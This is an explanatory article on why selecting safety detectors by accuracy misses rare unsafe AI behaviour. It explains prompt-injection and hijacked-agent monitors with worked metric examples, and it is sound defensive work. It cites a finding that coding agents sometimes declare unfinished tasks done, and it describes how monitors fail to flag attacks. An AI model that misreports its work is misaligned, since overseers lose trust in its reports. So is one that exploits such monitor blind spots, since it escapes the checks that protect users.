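# Choosing metrics and hyperparameters when unsafe behaviour is rare: how selection by accuracy can miss the failures that matter

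## Background: detecting rare unsafe behaviour and choosing a model

A detector of unsafe behaviour is a classifier that reads a request to an AI model, the model's answer, or the record of an AI agent's actions, and either flags it as unsafe or lets it pass. Developers usually train many candidate detectors, score each one on labelled examples, and keep the one with the best score. How well this works depends on which metric they use, especially when unsafe examples are rare.

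If ten of 1,000 transcripts are unsafe, a detector that calls every transcript safe is 99% accurate but catches none of the unsafe ones. A detector that caught eight of the ten, with 20 false alarms, would be only 97.8% accurate, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox. It gets worse as the share of unsafe examples, called the prevalence, falls. If only one transcript in 10,000 is unsafe, the detector that calls everything safe is 99.99% accurate.

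### What detectors look for, and how rare it is

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but that training does not stop all misuse, so they add separate classifiers that flag unsafe requests and responses. Such monitors are now standard for the most advanced models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper. Classifiers that read text add delay and computation. Probes need less computation. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text.

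Other detectors look for prompt injection, which is text intended to override a model's instructions. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, describe a common arrangement in which the detector screens input before it reaches the model, blocking whatever it classifies as malicious and forwarding the rest. The detector can therefore err by forwarding an attack or by blocking a legitimate request.

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent will read. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) study detectors that review the record of an agent's tool calls after the session and pass suspicious sessions to an analyst.

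Unsafe cases are a small minority of real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. These messages come from people in distress, not attackers, but the detection problem is the same. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that the company's misuse classifiers refused 0.05% of queries in a trial on real traffic. Misbehaviour by coding agents seems to be more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real transcripts, found severe overselling of success, such as declaring an unfinished task done, in 1.8% of sessions. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks of agents to be a small but unknown share of sessions.

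Unsafe examples are much more common in test sets than in ordinary traffic. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of each test set that mixed both classes. One test set in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) has 432 tool outputs with an injection and 585 without. Developers collect unsafe examples on purpose because, at a prevalence of 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 messages holds about one unsafe message, which is too few to estimate a miss rate. OpenAI fills its own tests with conversations that are especially likely to draw a bad response, and warns that the error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

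The accuracy paradox is reversed when most test examples are attacks, because a detector can then score well by flagging everything. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, ran four prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 examples, 88.2% of them attacks, so a detector that flags every input would be 88.2% accurate. The language model GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, missed 7,163 attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of the benign inputs, which works out to a lower accuracy of about 83%. Lan and colleagues do not report accuracy, and they warn that their mixture does not reflect the natural prevalence of attacks.

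### Four counts and the metrics built from them

The positive class is the one a detector has to find, which here is the unsafe class. Every example falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe example | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| Safe example | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

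The basic metrics are all ratios of these four counts. The right-hand column gives their values for the detector that flags nothing among ten unsafe and 990 safe transcripts.

| Metric | Formula | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 99% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined (0/0) |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% |
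| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 | 50% |
| F-beta | (1 + β²) TP / ((1 + β²) TP + β² FN + FP) | 0 |

Recall is the share of unsafe examples that the detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe. All three depend on which cases the evaluators include. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in web pages, generally excludes cases where the detecting model failed, refused to answer or gave a malformed response, so a refusal on an attacked page normally does not count as a miss.

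A little algebra shows where the accuracy paradox comes from. Write p for the prevalence. Then

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate).

At a prevalence of 1%, going from zero recall to perfect recall adds one percentage point to accuracy. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 1% adds about as much. Balanced accuracy replaces the weights p and 1 − p with one half each, so both classes count equally regardless of prevalence. Worst-class recall is the lower of the two classes' recalls, which is zero for a detector that flags nothing.

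F-beta is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, where beta sets how many times as important recall is as precision. With beta at 1 it is the F1 score, which is low if either precision or recall is low. F-beta does not count true negatives, so many easy safe examples cannot inflate it. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that the same predictions can look highly effective under one metric and inadequate under another, because each metric penalises errors differently.

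Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one class, so a change in prevalence alone does not affect them, but it does change precision. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If half of all inputs are unsafe, about 99% of its flags are correct. At a prevalence of 1%, fewer than half of its flags are correct, and at 0.01%, fewer than one in a hundred are. OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

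Most detectors produce a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold, so each number in the table applies to only one threshold. Two other common metrics cover all thresholds, though researchers disagree about which suits a rare class. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unsafe example gets a higher score than a random safe one. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve and, like precision, depends on prevalence.

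### From many candidates to one detector

Developers use a metric at three points in making a detector: as the loss that training minimises, as the selection metric for choosing one candidate out of many, and as the score they report at the end. These are usually not the same metric.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize a loss, usually the log loss, which grows as the model gives a lower probability to the correct label. The log loss is an average over all examples, so at 1% prevalence, 99 of every 100 terms come from safe ones. Developers can add class weights to make errors on the rare class count more.

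A classifier's loss can fall without reducing the number of attacks it misses. Lan and colleagues took Prompt Guard 2, a small ready-made classifier for prompt injection, and applied temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's raw scores by a constant chosen to minimise the log loss on a separate set of examples. On the test set, the log loss of the larger version fell from 5.064 to 1.104. The classifier missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks both before and after the change, because the rescaling moves no score across the threshold of 0.5.

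Developers need to compare candidate models on data that was not used in training. They therefore split their labelled examples into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for comparing candidates, and a test set for the final evaluation. *Cross-validation*, part of the manual for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains why a training set and a test set are not enough. If developers adjust settings until the test score looks good, knowledge of the test set leaks into the model, and the score no longer measures performance on new data.

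Hyperparameters are settings that training does not learn, such as the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple), the class weights and the number of passes through the data. A grid search tries every combination of the values that a developer lists. An example in scikit-learn's *Tuning the hyper-parameters of an estimator* has 12 candidates. Four use one version of a classifier, each with a different value of a regularisation setting. The other eight use a second version and combine the same four values with two values of another setting.

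scikit-learn's *GridSearchCV*, the library's tool for such searches, uses cross-validation in place of a single validation set. By default it cuts the data into five parts, called folds, with the same mix of classes in each. It trains every candidate five times, each time on four folds, and scores it on the fifth. For the 12 candidates that means 60 training runs. The tool then keeps the setting with the highest average score and trains it once more on all the data. Rare classes make for thin folds. Ten unsafe transcripts leave two per fold, so recall on any one fold can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

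For classifiers, the tool averages accuracy unless the user asks for another score. In their tuning guide, the library's developers call accuracy "often uninformative" when the classes are unbalanced. The user can change the score by setting one argument, `scoring`, and scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* includes a short code example of a search that ranks candidates by F-beta with beta set to 2. A user who requests several metrics must name the one used to select the best candidate before the tool will return a finished model, but a user who omits `scoring` gets no prompt to choose a metric.

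Developers of neural networks also choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They keep the checkpoint with the best validation score, so a metric that favours models that flag little or nothing in a grid search also favours such checkpoints.

Classifiers in scikit-learn predict the positive class when its probability exceeds 0.5. Scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* describes such cut-offs as "hard-coded" and a poor fit for most uses. It gives the example of physicians looking for tumours, who should act on a probability much lower than 0.5 because they would rather order some needless tests than miss a cancer. In an insurance example on the same page, the best threshold is around 0.02. The library's tool for tuning the threshold on held-out data maximises balanced accuracy by default. Someone who accepts the defaults for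 both model selection and threshold tuning therefore picks the model by accuracy and the threshold by balanced accuracy.

A detector that ranks examples fairly well can still miss most attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Jev, a commercial decision model in the comparison by Lan and colleagues, has an AUROC of 0.871 but misses 64.9% of attacks at that threshold. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 miss more than 90%. Tuning the threshold can give very different values from one training run to the next. Shire and Kim trained the same network from five random seeds and each time chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, probably because many thresholds gave nearly the same F1 and chance determined which scored highest.

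Outsiders choose among finished detectors by their reported scores. Shire and Kim's detector had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data, but it also blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, which nobody could have guessed from the F1. These prompts were hard negatives, safe examples that closely resemble unsafe ones. Shire and Kim chose them to provoke false alarms, so the blocking rate is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

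Some researchers instead report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, often 1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* includes this metric because a detector that screens every tool output sees far more benign outputs than injected ones. The reported recall tends to overstate performance in deployment because the researchers, as they acknowledge, set the threshold on the same benign examples they test on, whereas a company would have to set it in advance.

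The choice of metric can change which detector ranks first. Among the four detectors that Lan and colleagues compared, the GPT-5.5 judge has the highest AUROC, 0.897, and misses the fewest attacks at a threshold of 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Jev has the highest recall, 12.5%, compared with 8.4% for the judge. A buyer who can tolerate few false alarms would therefore choose Jev despite the judge's higher AUROC, and would still miss seven in eight attacks.

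## A worked grid search with 100 unsafe transcripts in 10,000

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a validation set of 10,000 agent transcripts, 100 of them unsafe, and a grid search has produced four candidate detectors. Candidate A flags nothing. B flags 20 transcripts, of which 15 are unsafe. C flags 150, of which 60 are unsafe, and D flags 790, of which 90 are unsafe.

| | Caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 | Balanced accuracy |
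|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 99.00% | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| B | 15 | 5 | 99.10% | 15% | 75.0% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 57.5% |
| C | 60 | 90 | 98.70% | 60% | 40.0% | 0.48 | 0.55 | 79.5% |
| D | 90 | 700 | 92.90% | 90% | 11.4% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 91.5% |

If the developer selects by accuracy, the search returns B, which misses 85 of the 100 unsafe transcripts. C catches four times as many as B, yet on accuracy it ranks below A, which catches none. Selecting by F1 or F2 returns C, while selecting by balanced accuracy or worst-class recall returns D.

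### What each metric takes a miss to cost

Accuracy depends only on the number of errors, so a miss and a false alarm each lower it by the same 0.01 percentage points. B makes 90 errors (85 misses and 5 false alarms), C makes 130 and D makes 710.

Suppose instead that one miss does as much harm as c false alarms. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, the total is 100c for A, 85c + 5 for B, 40c + 90 for C and 10c + 700 for D. B does less harm than A once c exceeds 1/3. C does less harm than B once c exceeds 85/45, or about 1.9, and D does less harm than C once c exceeds 610/30, or about 20.3.

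| Cost of a miss (c) | A | B | C | D | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 26.25 | 100 | 702.5 | A |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 130 | 710 | B |
| 10 | 1,000 | 855 | 490 | 800 | C |
| 99 | 9,900 | 8,420 | 4,050 | 1,690 | D |

A developer who selects by accuracy therefore acts as if missing a hijacked agent is no worse than having an analyst open one harmless transcript. Other metrics imply different weights for these two errors.

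Cost-sensitive learning is the standard way to handle such unequal costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets it out for classifiers that estimate probabilities. Let q be the probability that a transcript is unsafe, and let c be the cost of passing an unsafe transcript relative to flagging a safe one. Passing the transcript has an expected cost of q × c, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − q, so flagging has the lower expected cost when q exceeds 1/(1 + c). This cut-off is one half when c is 1 and just under 5% when c is 20. It can therefore be right to flag a transcript that is probably safe. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

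The same rule explains why the winner changes where it does. Suppose C flags everything that B flags, and D flags everything that C flags. Going from B to C adds 130 flags, of which 45 (35%) are correct. Going from C to D adds 640 flags, of which 30 (under 5%) are correct. Extra flags raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, so neither step is an improvement when a miss and a false alarm count equally.

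Correct flags take work too, since an analyst spends as long on a flagged transcript that proves unsafe as on one that proves harmless. The weight given to a miss should therefore reflect how much worse a miss is than a catch, relative to how much worse a false alarm is than letting a safe transcript pass. Elkan points to a well-known credit dataset whose published costs get this wrong. They put the cost of refusing a loan at 0 if the customer would have defaulted and at 1 if the customer would have repaid, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

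Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, rewrote the common metrics as expected costs, which makes explicit how heavily each one weights a miss relative to a false alarm. Balanced accuracy weights each error by the inverse of its class's frequency, regardless of how much harm the error does. At 1% prevalence a miss therefore counts as much as 99 false alarms, which is well inside D's range. *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (2014) lists this ratio as going to infinity as the class becomes rarer, and at 0.01% prevalence it is already 9,999.

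F-beta is harder to read as a price. In Ferrer's form,

1 − F-beta = (β² × misses + false alarms) / (β² × unsafe examples + flagged examples).

With beta at 1, the numerator is the same error count that determines accuracy, 90 for B and 130 for C. C has the better F1 because its denominator is 250 and B's is 120. Ferrer finds this odd because, if two detectors have the same numerator, the one that flags more transcripts gets the higher score whether or not the extra flags are correct.

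The number of false alarms that F-beta treats as equal to one miss depends on the best score F that any candidate in the search reaches. Rearranging the formula gives this number as (1 + β²)/F − 1. In the example it is about 3.2 for F1 and 8.2 for F2, and C has the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms in both cases. If the best F1 in the grid were only 0.10, the number would be 19. Under F1, developers with weak candidates therefore accept many more false alarms to avoid one miss than developers with strong candidates do, even if a miss is equally harmful for both.

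Theoretical results on the best threshold are consistent with this. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) proves that the classifier with the highest F-beta flags examples whose probability of being unsafe is above a fixed threshold, and that this threshold is never more than 1/(1 + β²), or one half for F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that when a detector gives every example the same score, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1.

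Accuracy can still be a suitable metric for some rare classes. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, compare two classifiers on 100 examples, 20 of them positive. The first never flags anything and is 80% accurate, while the second catches 15 positives with 30 false alarms and is 65% accurate. If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the first classifier's weighted errors total 180 and the second's total 75. If the two errors count equally, the first classifier is better, and Lombardo and colleagues argue that it should not be penalised merely for always predicting the common class. In their simulations of customer loss and credit scoring, accuracy tracked the true cost better than many metrics designed for imbalanced data whenever errors on the common class were the more expensive ones.

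For unsafe behaviour, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, but how much more depends on what a flag does. If a flag adds a transcript to an analyst's queue, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If it blocks a paying customer's request, a false alarm does more harm, so a miss is equivalent to fewer false alarms. Developers may be able to give only a rough range for this ratio, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes scores that average the harm from errors over such a range. In the example, someone who knows only that a miss is as bad as 5 to 20 false alarms should choose C.

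Few researchers seem to evaluate classifiers this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), with a share above 50%. Papers rarely used scores that average over many weightings of missed cases against false alarms.

Giving every miss the same weight also assumes that all misses are about equally bad. Lombardo and colleagues tested this assumption by letting a few very large customers account for most of a company's revenue. Their cost-weighted accuracy stopped tracking the true cost well when roughly 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than about 60% of revenue. The metric would have the same problem on a set of transcripts in which one act of sabotage outweighs dozens of minor violations.

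### The threshold that maximises accuracy

The choice of metric can matter even when the model is very good. A detector whose probabilities are exactly right still reaches its highest accuracy by flagging a transcript only when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds one half.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transcript is unsafe, given its score, are the odds before seeing the score multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more common that score is among unsafe transcripts than among safe ones. At 1% prevalence the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 99 before flagging raises accuracy. At 0.01% prevalence it must exceed 9,999.

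Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe transcripts are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The detector then has an AUROC of 0.92, which most people would call good. Its accuracy is highest when it flags scores above 1 + ln(99)/2, or about 3.30, where the likelihood ratio e^(2x − 2) equals 99, the ratio of safe to unsafe transcripts. Only about 10% of unsafe transcripts score that high, so among 10,000 transcripts the detector catches about ten of the 100 unsafe ones, with about five false alarms and an accuracy of 99.05%.

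The same detector behaves very differently when the developer sets the threshold for another price.

| Cost of a miss (c) | Threshold | Recall | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest accuracy) | 3.30 | 10% | 5 | 99.05% |
| 5.2 (highest F1) | 2.47 | 32% | 67 | 98.65% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 44% | 158 | 97.9% |
| 99 (highest balanced accuracy) | 1.00 | 84% | 1,571 | 84.1% |

A better model helps. If the mean score of unsafe transcripts is 3 instead of 2, AUROC rises to 0.98, and recall at the most accurate threshold rises from 10% to 49%. The better model still misses about half of the unsafe transcripts at that threshold because accuracy weights a miss and a false alarm equally. The weaker model catches 84% at the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the better model's recall at its most accurate threshold falls to 6%.

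Accuracy can even be highest when a classifier is worst at detecting the rare class. In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) derived exact formulas for linear classifiers trained on large imbalanced datasets. On test data as imbalanced as the training data, accuracy was highest when the imbalance was heaviest, although the classifier then did no better than chance on the rare class. AUROC does little to reveal this because it does not depend on the constant that a linear classifier adds to every score, which is the part that imbalance distorts most.

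### How hyperparameters move a model towards silence

Several common hyperparameters in a grid search affect how many transcripts a detector flags at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

Class weights do so most directly. If a developer gives each unsafe example a weight of w in the loss, a model that fits the weighted data well will overstate the odds of unsafe by a factor of w. A cut-off of 0.5 on its output then corresponds to a true probability of 1/(1 + w), which is the right cut-off when a miss is w times as bad as a false alarm. The rows of the last table therefore also apply to the two-distribution detector trained with class weights of 1, 10 and 99. If the developer searches over those three weights and selects by accuracy, the search will choose a weight of 1, even though the grid includes the larger weights that would catch more unsafe transcripts.

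Changing the mix of training examples has a similar effect. Elkan proved that, for a learner with a threshold of 0.5, the developer can make a missed unsafe transcript count c times as much as a false alarm by multiplying the number of safe examples by 1/c. If c is 20, the developer keeps 495 of the 9,900 safe transcripts. Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the original data and moving the threshold afterwards, because rebalancing has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn.

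Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013) proved in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* that, under mild conditions, tuning the threshold on data and balancing the loss both approach the best possible balanced accuracy as data accumulate. Loffredo and colleagues point out that this result assumes unlimited data. They find that simple reweighting does worse than more elaborate ways of adding rare examples when a model has about as many inputs as training examples.

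Regularisation can make a detector flag almost nothing without changing how it ranks transcripts. In the example with two normal distributions, the logarithm of the true odds rises by 2 for each unit of score. Suppose a strong penalty halves that slope but does not apply to the model's constant term, which adjusts to keep the average predicted probability at 1%. The predicted probability then exceeds one half only for scores above about 5.1, and recall falls from 10% to under 0.1%. AUROC stays at 0.92. Accuracy falls from 99.05% to 99.00%, a difference of five errors in 10,000 that chance can easily reverse when only 100 examples are unsafe.

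*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero, 2024) reports a related effect in language models, where the rare classes are rare tokens (words or pieces of words). Small models were trained on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay, a form of regularisation. As weight decay went from 0 to 1, the average training loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068, while a loss that counts every token type equally rose from 0.066 to 0.163. The average therefore showed little of the damage to rare tokens. Per-token accuracy fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%, so the models mostly lost confidence in rare tokens and seldom got them wrong. In a detector with a fixed cut-off, a loss of confidence alone can be enough to make it miss an unsafe transcript.

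More regularisation can lead a classifier to flag more samples. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *Improved shrunken centroid classifiers for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, studied classifiers that shrink the class averages towards each other and then assign each sample to the class with the nearest average. They simulated 100 training samples, split 90 to 10, with 10,000 variables of which only 100 carried information. Choosing the amount of shrinkage by error rate left almost all the noise variables in, which biased the classifier towards the common class. Recall was 11% on the rare class and 95% on the common one. Choosing by the geometric mean of the two recalls led to much more shrinkage, and recall became 64% on the rare class and 63% on the common one. On data with the original 90-to-10 split, the first classifier would be about 87% accurate and the second about 63%, so selecting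 by accuracy would still choose the first, which was less regularised and flagged fewer samples.

Depth is the setting that matters in a decision tree. A tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and by default flags a leaf only if more than half of its training examples are unsafe. At the root, 1% are unsafe. If a split finds a group in which the odds of unsafe are ten times higher, about 9% of that group is unsafe, and the tree still does not flag it. A second split just as good raises the share to slightly over one half. A tree of depth one therefore flags nothing, even though it has found a useful signal. Deeper trees can isolate purer leaves, but those leaves hold few examples and may not hold up on new data. Tree-building programs counter this by pruning, which removes splits that do not seem to help. Elkan notes that C4.5, a widely used tree-building program, often prunes a tree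 to a single node that predicts the common class for everything when all other classes are rare.

Balancing a decision tree's training set changes which leaves give the rare class a probability above one half, and adjusting the leaves for the true class mix undoes this. Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, balanced the training sets of 26 classification tasks and then made that adjustment. For a class naturally outnumbered five to one, a leaf then had to hold more than five times as many rare as common examples before the tree would predict the rare class. The adjustment lowered the error rate by a relative 10.6%, so it suits a developer who wants few errors in total. Weiss and Provost add that practitioners sometimes skip it on purpose when errors on the rare class matter more.

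The length of training matters because networks tend to learn the common class first. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a classifier on data with a 60-to-1 imbalance. Within the first pass through the data, recall on the common class reached 100%, while recall on the rare class stayed at zero. Gains on the common class outweigh any losses on the rare one until the common class is nearly learned. Francazi and colleagues note that this also slows hyperparameter tuning, because differences between settings appear only after very long runs. A search that uses short runs to save money may compare candidates that have not yet begun to flag anything.

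The effect of class weights also depends on how long the model trains. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Without weights, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all of these distinctions by about step 70. In their theoretical model, this advantage disappears if training continues until the network fits every example. The same class weight can therefore produce a very different detector after five passes than after fifty, and a grid that varies only one of these settings will not show the difference.

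These effects explain why selection by accuracy tends to favour detectors that flag little. At low prevalence, many settings produce more false alarms than correct flags, so they have lower accuracy than a model that flags nothing. Settings that beat that model gain very little, such as the 0.05 points in the two-distribution example.

Whichever metric it uses, a grid search can only select from the candidates in the grid. *Specifying a scoring criterion for model selection*, an example from the Python library groupyr, tunes the penalty strength of a regularised regression once by accuracy and once by F1, on data with about 3% positives. The introduction mentions a modest gain from F1, but the printed results for the two selected models are identical: accuracy 0.920, F1 0.167 and balanced accuracy 0.596.

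### Recall alone, and a rebalanced validation set

Since selecting by accuracy neglects misses, a developer might select by recall instead, which would pick D from the original four candidates. But a fifth candidate that flags all 10,000 transcripts would then win with 100% recall, despite 9,900 false alarms. It would be the best choice only if a miss were worse than 920 false alarms. Selecting by precision alone has the opposite problem, because a detector that flags a single unsafe transcript has perfect precision even though it misses the other 99. Recall becomes usable when the developer also limits false alarms. With a maximum false-positive rate of 1%, C wins, and with a maximum of 0.5%, B does.

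Another common response is to balance the validation set. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe transcripts, accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy: 50.0% for A, 57.5% for B, 79.5% for C and 91.5% for D. The winner changes from B to D. Lombardo and colleagues show that accuracy on a balanced set matches the true harm from errors only when the ratio of harm between a miss and a false alarm equals the ratio of safe to unsafe transcripts, which is 99 here. By balancing the set, the developer has gone from counting a miss as one false alarm to counting it as 99, possibly without deciding to.

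Intermediate mixes imply intermediate prices. If a share s of the validation set is unsafe and the true prevalence is p, selecting by accuracy amounts to a price of

c = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − p) / p].

If 10% of the test transcripts are unsafe and the true prevalence is 1%, choosing by accuracy on the test set is equivalent to counting each missed unsafe transcript as 11 false alarms at the true prevalence, and C has the highest accuracy at 95.2%. In this example, B is most accurate when the unsafe share is between about 0.3% and 1.9%, C from there to about 17%, and D above that. The lowest unsafe share in the agent test sets that Abbasi and colleagues audited was 16%, so D would usually have the highest accuracy on test sets like those.

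Developers can keep an enriched validation set and still select for the conditions they expect. Ferrer recommends measuring the error rate of each class on the data as they are, and then combining the two rates using the expected prevalence and the chosen costs:

expected cost per transcript = p × c × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

The best choice depends as much on the expected prevalence as on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If only 0.1% of transcripts are unsafe in use, B raises more than three false alarms for every unsafe transcript it catches, and A has the highest accuracy. C becomes the best choice only when a miss is more than about 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and D only when it is more than about 205 times as bad.

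## Ten thousand trained models: choosing by accuracy or by the worst class

Researchers have compared real models in the same way that the worked example compared invented ones. Most of their work concerns classifiers that are accurate on average but fail on a small subgroup. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for *Change is Hard* (2023), using 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, chest X-rays, clinical notes and online text. The algorithms ranged from plain training, which minimises the average loss, to methods designed to protect small groups.

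In this literature, a group is a class combined with another attribute. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the classifier has to recognise blond hair and the attribute is gender, which makes four groups. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.9%) show blond men. A classifier that learns to associate blond hair with women can be very accurate overall and still miss many of these men. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, so when that group is blond men, it is the recall on them. CivilComments, another of the 12 datasets, is closer to detecting unsafe behaviour because the classifier has to flag toxic online comments. Its groups depend on which of eight demographic identities a comment mentions.

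Yang and colleagues mainly studied the case in which nobody has labelled the attribute. Without those labels, a developer can calculate accuracy, AUROC or recall on blond people, but not recall on blond men.

### The cost of keeping the wrong checkpoint

Yang and colleagues compared selection metrics by calculating each one on validation data throughout every training run. For each metric, they kept the checkpoint with the best value and measured its worst-group accuracy on the test set. They compared the result with an oracle, an imaginary developer who uses the test results to pick the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each metric lost relative to the oracle. Their main comparison covers six datasets, and an appendix covers all 12.

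| Metric for choosing the checkpoint | Average, six datasets | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | CivilComments | Average, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class recall | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Worst-class F1 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| AUROC | 8.4 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 10.2 |

Within each run, only the stopping point differed. Stopping points chosen by accuracy lost about 13 more points on average than those chosen by worst-class recall, and about 30 more on CheXpert. The CheXpert figure for accuracy has a spread of ±24.9 points, so the loss must have been small for some models and much larger for others.

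The loss from selecting by accuracy grew with the imbalance between the classes, as expected, because accuracy gives larger classes more weight. The loss was only 1.9 points on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the larger class makes up about 57% of examples. It was 5.1 points on a set of X-rays with a 60% majority, 13.7 on CivilComments (about 83%) and 18.6 on CelebA (85%). On the two datasets with a majority of about 90%, it was 19.9 and 30.9 points. The average loss over all 12 datasets is smaller because several of the other six have classes of nearly equal size, and there accuracy and balanced accuracy did equally well.

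Selecting models by AUROC lost fewer points than selecting by accuracy, but more than selecting by the metrics based on recall. AUROC does not depend on whether the rare class scores above the threshold. Selecting by log loss, which many developers use to decide when to stop training, was almost as bad as selecting by accuracy and lost an average of 9.8 points over the 12 datasets.

Yang and colleagues also tried keeping the checkpoint with the smallest difference between class recalls. This worked about as well as balanced accuracy on the six main datasets, but it lost 27.2 points on NICO++, an image dataset with 60 classes. A model can have equal recalls because it is equally bad on every class. Worst-class recall avoids this problem because it rises only when the weakest class improves.

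### Tuning for the average can disable the remedy

An experiment in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain why selection by accuracy does so badly. The paper tuned the hyperparameters of three algorithms that aim to help small groups without group labels in the training data. It tuned each algorithm once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for worst-group accuracy.

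The algorithms differ in how they find the examples that need more weight. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, records which training examples that model misclassifies, then trains a second model on data in which those examples appear many times. Learning from Failure trains two models side by side. The first is deliberately biased towards easy examples, and the second gives more weight to examples the first fits poorly. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of the data, made up of the examples with the highest current loss.

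The next table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set. The other dataset, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

| | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
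| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When Liu and colleagues tuned plain training for the worst group, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All three special algorithms did worse than that when tuned for average accuracy. A developer who adopted one of them to protect blond men, then tuned it for average accuracy, would have done better with plain training tuned for the worst group.

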